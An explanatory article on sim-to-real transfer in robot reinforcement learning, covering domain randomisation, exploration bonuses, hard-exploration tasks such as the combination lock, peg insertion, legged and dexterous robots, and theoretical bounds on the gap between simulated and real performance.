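# Domain randomisation and exploration bonuses in sim-to-real transfer, and where they fail on hard-exploration tasks

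## What do sim-to-real transfer and hard exploration mean?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control program in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. No simulator matches the world exactly, so a program that works in simulation may fail on the robot. Domain randomisation addresses this mismatch by varying the simulator's physics or visuals, usually for each practice attempt, so that the finished program can tolerate a real environment it was not trained in. A separate problem arises in hard-exploration tasks, where rewards are so rare that the program can practise for a very long time without succeeding once. Exploration bonuses address this by giving the program extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it finds successes it would otherwise miss.

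### One robot task, in the language of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. When it acts, its surroundings change and it receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase these rewards.

*Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it to teach a robot arm to push a peg into a hole that the arm cannot see. The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and its control program works without a camera or a force sensor. The program isn't told where the hole is, how large the peg is or how the peg sits in the gripper. It gets the arm's joint readings and a record of its own commands. Contact shows up in the joint readings because a peg that catches on a rim makes the joints move a little differently than they would from the commands alone.

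The *state* is the full situation at one instant: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and tilt of the peg, and the position of the hole. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a small change to the target angle of each joint, which the real arm makes fifty times a second. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next after an action. Physics determines the next state, or an approximation of physics does in a simulator. The *reward* is the number the agent then receives. Bronars and colleagues give a bonus when the peg sits fully in its hole, and one-time bonuses for milestones such as the opening first capturing the peg.

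An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Writing π for the policy and M for the environment, training looks for the π that makes the expected return as large as possible:

J_M(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

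The E averages over everything left to chance, such as where the episode starts. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one.)

A policy can observe much less than the full state. The peg policy never observes the hole, and one set of joint readings gives little information about where the hole might be. So the network also takes in the last 0.6 seconds of readings, which can show that the peg has just caught on something or dropped. A policy with this kind of memory is called a *history-dependent policy*.

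### Why robots train in simulators, and what simulators get wrong

Practice on physical robots is slow and expensive. The RT-1 project, for example, needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect roughly 130,000 demonstrations (He and Xu, 2026, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*). Reinforcement learning is also dangerous, because a robot's behaviour early in training is close to random and a real arm can break itself or hurt someone.

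Practice is faster to collect in simulation. Bronars and colleagues ran 12,288 simulated worlds in parallel, each of which could hold a different peg and hole. Even if each world ran only at real-time speed, one second would yield more than three hours of practice. With minutes of simulated training and no human demonstrations, the robot in *ZeroBot* (2026) learns to move an object it has never handled.

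Simulators misrepresent the real world in ways that *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues. Contact is among the worst sources of error. Real materials deform under pressure, and two touching surfaces can stick, slip or separate from moment to moment. To run quickly, simulators approximate this behaviour with contact at single points, simplified friction laws or imaginary springs, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the robot.

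Simulators also get shapes wrong. MuJoCo, the physics engine in the peg experiment, computes collisions from an object's convex hull, which is the object with all its hollows filled in, so a plate with a hole is treated as solid. Bronars and colleagues tried three automatic ways of restoring the hole, at their default settings, and dropped a centred 16-millimetre peg with 0.1 millimetres of clearance on each side. The peg stopped on the rim or jammed every time, so they wrote their own part generator.

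Friction is hard to model, and simulators often have too little of it. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that a policy trained with too little friction learns motor commands that are too weak to get the real robot moving.

Actuators, the motors and gears that turn commands into motion, also differ between simulation and reality. Most simulators assume that a motor instantly delivers torque in exact proportion to the request. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) found that a robot hand had play in its gears, joints that stuck before moving, motors that weakened at speed, and slow responses. Drive electronics also add delays, as do communication links that hold back or lose messages. A policy trained without delays may move the robot jerkily when they occur.

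Simulated cameras also differ from real ones. Simple renderers leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion. Simulated depth sensors often return clean readings where real ones return none, such as on shiny surfaces.

Some of these errors are wrong numbers, which careful measurement can correct, and others are missing mechanisms. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of robots whose drawer pulls keep stalling in one office kitchen, although the same pulls succeed in simulation. The real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks, and no choice of friction value will add them.

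Training can also magnify the effect of a small flaw in the simulator. An algorithm that reinforces whatever scores well will reinforce behaviour that scores well only because of that flaw. Muratore and colleagues trace the term "reality gap" to researchers who suspected that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models badly.

How should one measure the damage? Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a single policy's return between them, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The performance gap has an odd property, though: a policy that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. For someone who has to run the robot, the more useful quantity is the *sim-to-real gap*, the return lost in the *target environment* (the robot, world or task where the policy will finally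 be at work) because the policy trained in a simulator and not for that environment:

sim-to-real gap = J_target(best policy for the target) − J_target(trained policy)

### Zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning

*Zero-shot transfer* means using a policy in the target environment without further training there. Bronars and colleagues tested the peg policy this way, and it succeeded in 173 of 237 real trials (73%). Its success rate was 73% to 80% on the five pegs that resembled its training parts, and 66%, 66% and 72% on the three outside the training range (a tighter fit, a larger peg and a taller handle).

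A project described as "zero-shot" may still have used real-world data. *Physical AI* warns that a project can use such data to calibrate the simulator, rebuild scenes or choose among candidate policies and still earn the label. The peg experiment is a mild case. Bronars and colleagues report deployment with no real-world data, but the damping and friction of their simulated arm came, sensibly, from measurements of a real one.

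*Fine-tuning* continues the training on data from the target environment, but it does not always work. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) describes a task in which a real robot arm had to push an object. Policies from the simulator failed zero-shot, even with domain randomisation. Fine-tuning the simulator's best policy also failed, settling on a poor solution in all six runs.

How often transfer works depends heavily on the task. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies for legged robots now routinely transfer without real-world fine-tuning, while policies for manipulation (using hands or grippers) typically still need some real-world data.

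In those six failed runs, the robot collected its new data with the policy that was failing. Further training helps only if the data contain something to learn from, and data collected in a simulator can lack this just as easily.

### Sparse reward and the combination lock

A reward is *sparse* if the agent receives it only at rare events, such as completing the task. Sparse rewards are popular because they are simple to specify and hard to misinterpret. In a peg-insertion task, for example, the reward can depend only on whether the peg is in the hole. But an agent that has never succeeded receives the same zero reward for good and bad attempts.

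The standard illustration of hard exploration is a combination lock. Suppose an agent must choose left or right 20 times in a row. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other puts the reward out of reach for the rest of that episode. The agent receives a reward only if it makes all 20 choices correctly.

An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. After a million episodes, the chance that it has never received the reward is still more than one in three.

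Each extra step doubles the number of possible sequences. The last column below is based on a hypothetical simulator that runs 12,288 random episodes every second, one for each parallel world in the peg experiment.

| Steps in the lock | Possible sequences | Average wait for one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | under a tenth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 85 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 24 hours |
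| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 2.8 years |
| 50 | about 1.13 quadrillion | 2,900 years |

Parallel simulation helps with short locks but hardly at all with long ones, because going from one simulated world to 12,288 adds only 13 or 14 steps to the length of lock an agent can open.

More actions make the reward harder to reach by random play. *PC-PG* (2020) uses a lock with H steps on which uniformly random play has a 10^(−H) chance of reaching the high reward, so six steps of this lock are about as hard as 20 steps of the two-action lock.

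A common way to explore is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and occasionally take a random one. This fails badly on the lock because no action looks better than any other until the first success. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states that any method that does not adapt its exploration to what it has already seen needs at least on the order of 2^H episodes.

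With the same lock and the same reward, an agent that adapts needs at most 21 episodes rather than a million, provided it can recognise each position in the lock and remember which action ended its chances there. Each failed episode then rules out one wrong action at one position. After at most 20 failures, no wrong actions remain, so the next episode must succeed.

This is *strategic exploration*, which means choosing a sequence of actions for what it will reveal or make reachable, often by giving up short-term reward. In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), a method that explored deliberately on a noisy lock earned less reward than its rivals while exploring, but that exploration later led it to states with much higher reward.

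Robot tasks are easier than the lock in one way, since many different motions will put a peg in a hole. But joint angles vary continuously, so a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state and cannot simply keep a list of what it has tried.

A *hard-exploration task* is one where random variation of the agent's actions almost never reaches the reward. A sparse reward doesn't always make a task this hard. In the peg experiment, each episode starts with the peg already touching the plate, typically about two centimetres from the hole, and the arm earns milestone bonuses on the way in. If the arm started across the room and was rewarded only for finishing the insertion, the task would be much more like the lock.

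### Exploring in training and exploring after deployment

The word "exploration" covers two different activities, and an agent can manage one without the other.

*Training-time exploration* is the search for reward while the policy is still learning. In the peg task, the policy discovers in the simulator that pressing down and sweeping sideways sometimes inserts the peg. The search produces a policy, and it may waste millions of episodes along the way without breaking anything.

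*Deployment-time exploration* is information gathering by a trained policy in an unfamiliar environment. For example, a policy for inserting pegs may have learned in training to search for a hole, but not where the hole is in a new setup. To find it, the policy slides the peg across the surface until the peg catches. This search happens on a real robot within a single attempt, so every wasted movement takes time or causes wear.

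Bronars and colleagues checked that this search responds to touch rather than following a fixed routine. In simulation, they compared it with a spiral search, a standard industrial method that moves the peg outward until it drops in. They gave the spiral search several advantages, including the peg's orientation and the best starting direction. The learned policy still travelled a median of 37 millimetres before inserting the peg, compared with 95 for the spiral search.

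*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the pots may be in any cabinet and the spices on any shelf. A robot trained in only one kitchen could learn to cook there, but it would have no need to learn how to search for a pot. Training across many kitchens could teach it to search, because the pots are in different places and it has to find them before it can cook.

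An exploration bonus affects the agent's search only during training. The deployed robot gets no bonus for opening a new cabinet, so if it opens one, it does so because opening cabinets raised its return in the simulated kitchens. Domain randomisation can give the agent a reason to search by moving the pots or the hole between episodes, but it cannot make the agent reach its first success. If a simulator always put the hole in the same place, a bonus might help the agent find the reward quickly, but the resulting policy could score perfectly in training without ever searching for the hole.

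## How does domain randomisation carry a policy from simulator to robot?

In the peg task, domain randomisation moves the hole between episodes. More often, engineers use it to vary quantities such as friction, mass and delay, because they don't know the exact values on the real robot.

### The procedure and its objective

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They began by choosing what to vary and how widely. Their simulator had 95 randomised parameters, including these:

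| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Controller gains (how hard the joints correct errors) | 0.5 to 2 times the default |

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter, and one complete set of values is called a *context*. Masses, friction and damping stay fixed until the episode ends, while the sensor noise and the delay between actions change at every step. The policy never receives the parameter values. The training algorithm pools episodes from many contexts and adjusts the policy to raise its average return. Peng and colleagues' training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster. The trained policy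 then runs on the real arm without further training (zero-shot transfer).

Writing c for a context and p for the distribution from which the simulator draws it, the objective is

J_DR(π) = E_{c∼p}[ J_c(π) ]

where J_c(π) is the policy's expected return in the simulator with context c. Nothing in this formula refers to the real robot, so any guarantee about the robot needs extra assumptions about how it relates to the simulated contexts.

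### Average return or worst case

A policy can have a high average return and still fail badly in some environments. Suppose one walking policy gets a return of 100 on nine floors out of ten, but falls on the tenth and gets nothing, while another gets 80 on all ten. The first policy has the higher average, 90 to 80, but most people would prefer a robot that runs the second because it works on every floor.

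*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) proposes training on the bad cases instead. Its objective is the average return over the worst fraction ε of contexts, called the conditional value at risk. With ε = 0.1, the two walking policies score 0 and 80, so the second ranks higher. With ε = 1, the objective is the ordinary average. The algorithm draws a batch of contexts, runs an episode in each and updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring fraction ε of episodes.

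Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper. Policies trained at a single body mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with ε = 0.1 on a spread of masses hopped well at almost every mass they tried, though only in simulation. Discarding the best episodes from the start made learning unstable when ε was small. This matters for hard exploration because they suggest it may hold back the early exploration that finds good behaviour. They therefore began with ε = 1, which discards no episodes, and lowered it after a few rounds.

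Another approach trains a second agent, an adversary, to apply the forces that most destabilise the robot. In the judgement of He and Xu, worst-case training of either kind helps when the target is unknown and failure is expensive, but otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly.

### Randomising what the robot sees

Visual randomisation changes the robot's camera images but not the physics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* to train a network that finds an object on a table from a single camera image. The network learned from simulated images labelled with the correct position, without reinforcement learning, and was not itself a policy.

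The images were deliberately unrealistic. Every surface got a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. The number and position of the lights varied, the camera moved within a small box, and up to ten other objects cluttered the table. Tobin and colleagues hypothesised that, with enough variety, the real world would be just one more variation to the network.

On 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. With that accuracy, a real arm using standard planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy depended on variety in the training images. With 10,000 images, it fell sharply when there were fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving clutter out of training raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

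In this task, the network can largely ignore variations in appearance, because a cube is in the same place whether it is red or striped. When the physics varies, the right push for a heavy puck may be wrong for a light one, so a policy may have to behave differently under different physical conditions.

### Randomising how the world moves

Peng and colleagues compared several policies for the puck task on the real arm. Of those trained with randomisation, a policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials and a memoryless one in 67% of 12. A memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed all ten of its trials. The policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of trials after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which changed how it slid.

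They also trained policies with one source of variation removed. Success fell to 64% with fixed arm masses and 48% with fixed puck friction. It fell furthest, to 29% and 25%, when they removed variation in the action delay and sensor noise respectively. The samples are small, but they suggest that timing and sensing errors can matter more than the masses and friction that people usually think of first. The ranking depends on the task. In *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022), randomising geometry mattered more than randomising dynamics.

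In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI combined visual and dynamics randomisation on a robot that is much harder to control. They trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block in its palm to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds on one goal or reached 50 goals in a row.

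Their simulator varied sizes, masses, friction, damping and gravity. It also included rough imitations of effects that the physics engine lacked, such as play in the motors, delayed actions and tracking markers that briefly disappear. They then left out groups of these variations and ran ten real trials of each resulting policy:

| Training | Median goals reached in a row |
|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 |
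| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No physics randomisation | 2 |
| No imitated motor, delay and tracking effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

The results varied widely, from 1 to 50 goals for the fully randomised policy alone, so the medians are rough. The same policy reached a median of 50 in simulation, so a large gap remained. Some failures came from details missing from the simulation, such as the edge of an object catching in a screw hole in the hand.

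Randomisation also made training much longer. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomisation and about 100 years with it, which took 1.5 hours and 50 hours respectively on the computers used.

### Choosing the ranges

The simplest way to choose ranges is by hand, usually by measuring the robot and adding a margin. This takes a lot of work, and the ranges may suit only that robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, reran the 2018 block policy after changing their hardware and simulator, and its average fell from 18.8 goals to 4.0. A new policy trained with essentially the old ranges averaged 2.7.

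Real data can guide the choice of distribution instead. He and Xu describe two such methods. SimOpt shifts the distribution until simulated movements match recorded real ones, and needs no real-world reward. BayRn scores a distribution by the real return of the policy it produces, then uses those scores to choose the next distribution. Both methods require running the robot to collect data, so they lose some of the appeal of training without it.

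The third option is to widen the ranges automatically during training. Akkaya and colleagues' method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with every parameter fixed at its measured value. It then repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to the edge of its current range and draws the others as usual. The range grows by a small step if the policy's average performance at that edge is good enough, and shrinks if it is too poor.

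On the block task, this raised the average from 2.7 goals under the hand-made ranges to 13.3 with the same training time. A much longer run reached 32.0. The group then applied the method to a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, and the robot had to turn them without dropping the cube. Akkaya and colleagues tested this by having the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and needs 43 successful moves. Using a cube with built-in sensors, their best policy completed at least half the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it completed half in two trials and never finished.

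Automatic ranges were only partly responsible for that result. After two weeks of training at reduced scale, neither the automatic nor the manual version completed half the sequence in any trial. The successful policy trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turned the same idea into an explicit optimisation problem. Their method, DORAEMON, makes the distribution p as spread out as it can while the policy still succeeds often enough:

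maximise H(p) subject to P(success) ≥ α

H is entropy, a measure of spread, and α is a success rate that the user sets, 0.5 in the experiments. A further limit stops p from changing too much in one update. If success falls below α, the method moves p back towards contexts where the policy does better. It estimates success from the training episodes themselves, whereas automatic domain randomisation runs extra episodes to test the edges of its ranges.

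In the real-robot test, the task was to push a box whose weight was off-centre to within 3 centimetres of a target. The researchers randomised 17 parameters and ran 30 real trials of each method. DORAEMON succeeded in 60%, their version of automatic domain randomisation in 27% and a policy without randomisation in 13%. Policies trained on the full ranges from the start never succeeded on the robot. They had already failed in simulation, where their success rate was 0.02%.

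The same wide ranges can therefore be useless at the start of training and helpful later. Akkaya and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which a new policy took longer to learn when their fixed ranges were wider. They suspect that on a hard enough task, wide enough ranges would leave too little reward to learn from.

### When the simulator lacks the mechanism

Randomising over wider ranges cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks, such as the damper on the office drawer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Sim-to-Real* with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Their original simulator overstated the motors' performance and left out the delay in signals to and from them. A policy trained in it could walk in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately.

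To fix both faults, they replaced the ideal motor formula with a curve that levels off, because a real motor's torque stops rising in proportion to the current as the current increases. They also measured the delay between a command and the sensor reading that showed its effect, and added it to the simulator. The delay was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy.

To see how much each remedy contributed, they trained three groups of 100 trotting controllers: one in the original simulator, one in the original simulator with random shoves to the robot's body, and one in the repaired simulator with shoves. They treat shoves as a form of randomisation because shoves and parameter changes had similar effects in their tests. They then ran the best three controllers from each group on the robot, three times each. All three groups did well in simulation, but only the controllers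 from the repaired simulator did well in reality. Repairing just the motors or just the delay was not enough.

A plausible reason the shoves didn't help is that they train the policy to recover from a disturbance, while a delay makes every correction arrive late. A controller that is stable with instant feedback can start to oscillate when its feedback is delayed, however well it recovers from a shove.

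Once the simulator contained the right mechanisms, Tan and colleagues narrowed the remaining gap between simulator and robot by randomising delay, motor strength, battery voltage and other quantities. The best combination also limited the policy's sensor readings to the body's tilt and how fast it was tilting, so the policy had less simulator detail to overfit. With that combination, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine real runs.

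### Why wide ranges make a policy cautious

Randomisation has a drawback even when training succeeds. For example, a robot that must slide a puck half a metre with a single shove should release it at 1.4 metres per second if the friction coefficient is 0.2, and at 2.8 if it is 0.8. A policy that cannot tell which surface it is on has to compromise. The faster shove sends the puck two metres on the slippery surface, probably off the table, and the slower one moves it only 12.5 centimetres on the rough surface. If losing the puck is penalised more than falling short, the policy with the best average return will push gently on both surfaces.

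Tan and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulation. Controllers trained with randomisation had steadier returns as masses, delays and other parameters changed, but lower average returns. Controllers trained without it did better when the simulator matched their training conditions, but could do much worse when it did not.

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse a policy performs when it does not know the context. They trained policies for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot and tested them in simulation, with friction, payload and motor strength changing during each episode. A policy trained by plain randomisation succeeded in 62.4% of episodes, compared with 76.2% for a policy given correct information about the context, which a real robot would not have. They describe the plain policy as "very conservative".

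The loss in performance isn't always this large. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw no significant loss on their hopper, possibly because one way of hopping suited all the masses they tried. Caution lowers performance a lot when different contexts call for different behaviour and the policy can't tell them apart.

### Inferring friction from ordinary movement

Memory helps a policy tell contexts apart. Joint readings from a few steps of walking can provide evidence about the load, the motor's strength and the ground, and Peng and colleagues' policy with memory could use this evidence. The block-turning hand could do the same with evidence about the block. After five seconds of handling, its network's memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

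That information appears to be useful. On the physical robot hand, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 goals, while two versions without memory reached 3.5 and 3. Policies with and without memory performed equally well in a simulator without randomisation, where there was nothing about the context to find out.

Kumar and colleagues built this kind of inference into rapid motor adaptation, a method that trains in two phases. In the first, the simulator provides 17 numbers describing payload, motor strength, friction and local terrain height. A small network compresses them into eight for the walking policy, and reinforcement learning trains the network and policy together. The policy can therefore learn to walk differently on ice and on carpet.

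A real robot has no access to those 17 numbers. In the second phase, a separate network learns to estimate the eight compressed numbers from the last half-second of joint readings and commands. The correct values are available in simulation, so this is ordinary supervised learning. It is one of several ways to pass on what a policy with privileged information has learned. A network trained only on smooth walking would not have learned to handle stumbles, so Kumar and colleagues ran the policy on the network's own inaccurate early estimates and trained the network to predict the correct values in the clumsy movements that resulted.

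Estimating the compressed numbers worked better than estimating friction and mass directly. In the simulated tests, the full method succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 56.5% for a version that estimated the physical parameters and 76.2% for the policy with correct information. Different physical causes can have the same effect on a robot's movement. A heavy load and a weak motor, for instance, may both make a leg lag behind its command. If they call for the same correction, the policy doesn't need to know which one is responsible.

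When the real robot stepped onto oiled plastic, the estimates changed, and it crossed in 90% of runs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with no more than six. With the estimating network switched off, it rarely fell under loads above eight kilograms but failed to move forward. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extended the method to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. Because the estimates are never perfect, the paper added a final phase that trains the walking policy further on them.

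The robot infers the friction passively, from the kind of steps it would have taken anyway. The peg policy, by contrast, has to sweep across the plate specifically to find the hole.

The basic two-phase method gives a policy no incentive to learn such a search. In the first phase, the policy already has the information, so it would gain nothing by testing the ground with a foot. In the second, the estimating network learns to interpret movements but does not choose them. A policy whose memory and actions are trained together, like that of Peng and colleagues, could in principle learn to make a test movement if that raised its return. But if normal walking already reveals the friction, training on varied friction gives even that policy little incentive to seek information.

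### Legged, humanoid and dexterous robots in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, randomisation was usually combined with other methods. Greater computing power had also shortened training. He and Xu report that in 2022, a system simulating thousands of four-legged robots on one graphics processor trained a policy to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. They also describe a 2025 method that gets a four-legged robot walking, zero-shot, after minutes of optimisation. Its simulator calculates how a small change in an action changes the outcome, so the policy relies less on trial and error.

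Correcting the simulator also matters for the agile whole-body movements that humanoid robots now perform. A 2025 system called ASAP records a humanoid's real movements, learns how they differ from the simulated ones and adds a learned correction to the simulator. It then fine-tunes the policy in the corrected simulator. This is similar to the correction of Minitaur's motor model, except that a neural network learns the correction instead of an engineer working it out from measurements.

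Work on robot hands still relies heavily on randomisation. *DexMani* (2026) trains a hand to rotate objects using vision, touch and joint readings. Its simulator adds noise to the joints and touch sensors, moves the camera, and varies the object's colour, the direction of the light, and the brightness and contrast of every image. The policy then runs on the real hand without fine-tuning. It receives each touch reading only as contact or no contact, so the simulator need not reproduce the exact force. The 2018 hand policy did not use touch because the touch sensors were too hard to model.

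Vision has improved too. He and Xu describe a 2025 system that rebuilds real scenes in detail inside the simulator. Policies trained there succeeded in 86% of real trials, compared with 98% for policies trained on real data. Researchers have also begun to use language models to set the randomisation ranges. In DrEureka, a 2024 system, a language model wrote both the reward function and the ranges, and the results matched those of human designers.

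These successes have had less independent checking than their number suggests. In a survey of 185 papers on robot transfer, many of which did not involve simulators, He and Xu graded one main claim from each paper. Only 15 papers reported both a comparison that isolated the cause of the improvement and a measure of how much the results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

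### A rare reward stays rare

Most of the policies in these experiments received frequent rewards. The block-turning hand earned reward at every step that brought the block closer to the requested orientation. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later project on turning a cube in a robot hand, also rewarded closeness to the goal and added a large bonus for reaching it. The walking robots earned reward for moving forward. In each case, even clumsy early attempts could earn slightly more or less reward, and the training algorithm could learn from those differences.

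The puck task is the exception, with a reward of −1 at every step unless the puck was within 7 centimetres of its target. Peng and colleagues trained the policy with *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the puck ended up. This works because any spot on the table could be the target, so learning to reach the wrong one still helps. Success was also not especially rare. If the puck and the target each land at random in the 30-centimetre square used for the real tests, the puck starts close enough to its target about one time in seven.

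A combination lock offers neither advantage. Let q_c be the chance that random actions reach the reward in context c. Under randomisation, the chance of success in any one episode is the average of these:

E_{c∼p}[ q_c ]

Suppose a robot faces the 20-step lock, and the simulator changes the floor's friction between episodes. If friction does not affect which choices are right, then q_c is 1 in 1,048,576 for every friction value, and so is the average. Randomisation could raise the average only by including contexts where the task is much easier, such as episodes that start with the robot near the end of the sequence.

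Widening the ranges automatically doesn't help either. Automatic domain randomisation expands a range only after the policy performs well at its edge, and DORAEMON needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time. If the robot never completes the 20 choices, neither method has a basis for widening the friction range, and the policy still has no reward to learn from.

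## When is a policy trained under randomisation guaranteed to work?

Even if the agent finds the reward in training and learns a policy with the highest average return across the simulated contexts, that policy may not be the best one for the real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves limits on how much return it can lose as a result. The limits depend on whether the agent can find out which environment it is in, and on whether it can recover from the mistakes it makes while finding out.

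### A set of simulators that includes the real world

Their simulator is a set of M environments. Each is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each transition. All M environments have the same states, actions and rewards, but their physics differs, so the same action can have different results. As usual in domain randomisation, the simulator picks one environment at random for each episode. Theorists call this a *latent Markov decision process* because the agent cannot see which environment was picked.

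Chen and colleagues then make two assumptions. The real environment, c*, is one of the M, although nobody knows which. And training returns π_DR, the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over all M. Writing V_c for the best return that any policy could earn in environment c, the sim-to-real gap becomes

Gap = V_{c*} − J_{c*}(π_DR)

The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the gap over an episode of H steps is at most H. A guarantee is useful only if it bounds the gap well below H.

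The results also depend on how quickly the agent can get around. For each pair of states, take the policy that makes the trip fastest on average. The *diameter*, D, is the expected length of the slowest of these trips:

D = max_{s≠s′} min_π E[steps from s to s′ under π]

If a robot arm takes fifty actions a second and can move between any two positions within a second, D is at most 50. If the agent can never leave some state, D is infinite.

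The last quantity is the *separation*, δ, which measures how easily the agent can tell environments apart. Every pair of environments, c and c′, must have at least one state s and action a for which

Σ_{s′} | P_c(s′ | s, a) − P_{c′}(s′ | s, a) | ≥ δ

Here P_c(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s of environment c. If a certain shove tips a box over 60% of the time in one environment and 50% in another, the probabilities of tipping and not tipping each differ by 0.1, so the sum is 0.2. One state and action that separates the two environments in this way is enough for each pair, but the agent may have to travel to reach that state.

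### How the loss grows with the length of an episode

The table gives the main results for finite sets, leaving out constant factors. S is the number of states.

| Situation | Gap | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| M separated environments | at most D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ | log³ H |
| M environments, separated or not | at most D √(M³ H log(MH)) | slightly faster than √H |
| Hardest sets of M environments, any policy | at least √(DMH) | √H |
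| Hardest sets when D has no limit | at least proportional to H | H |

When the environments are separated, a longer episode hardly increases the loss, because an agent can incur a one-time loss identifying its environment and then act optimally for the rest of the episode. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened the bound so that it grows only with log H.

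Without separation, two environments may be too alike to tell apart, and the agent may keep losing a little. The loss per step still shrinks as episodes get longer. If the episode length H quadruples, the total loss roughly doubles, so the loss per step roughly halves.

The lower bound means that no policy can do better than √H on every set. One hard case is a row of M slot machines that each pay out half the time, except for one that pays out slightly more often. The better machine differs between environments, and if its advantage is small enough, finding it takes much of the episode. The much smaller loss in the first row is consistent with this bound because the advantage in the hard cases shrinks as H grows, so no fixed δ separates their environments.

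These results describe how the loss grows, but the bounds can be too loose to be useful for a real robot. With ten environments, a diameter of ten steps and the unspecified constant set to 1, the second bound drops below H, the largest possible loss, only when an episode has about 1.7 million steps. At fifty actions a second, that takes more than nine hours.

### Why the best average policy cannot be far behind an explorer

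Chen and colleagues compare π_DR with a simpler policy, π̂, that explores first and then exploits what it has learned. They do not work out what π_DR itself does.

When the environments are separated, π̂ starts with a list of all M candidates. In each round, it picks two of them and finds the state and action where their predictions differ most. It then goes to that state and takes that action repeatedly until one candidate clearly predicts the results better, and removes the other from the list. After M − 1 rounds, the remaining candidate is almost certainly the real environment, and π̂ follows the best policy for it until the episode ends.

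The fastest route to the right state depends on the physics, which the agent hasn't yet identified. So π̂ tries the fastest route for each of the M environments in turn, for 2D steps each. The route for the real environment takes at most D steps on average, so it reaches the state within 2D steps at least half the time. One visit therefore takes on the order of MD steps. With M − 1 rounds, exploration takes about M²D steps, multiplied by the number of visits each test needs.

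Let C be the most that π̂ can lose in any of the environments. Since π_DR has the highest average return of all policies, its average loss cannot exceed that of π̂:

(1/M) Σ_c [ V_c − J_c(π_DR) ] ≤ C

No term in this sum is negative, because no policy can beat the best one for a given environment. In the worst case, the whole loss comes from the real environment, so the gap there is MC. This extra factor of M turns M² into the M³ in the table.

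That extra factor of M is there because a policy can have a small average loss and still do badly in one case. If the best possible return is 100 on every floor, the walking policy that falls on one floor in ten loses only 10 on average, but 100 on the floor where it falls.

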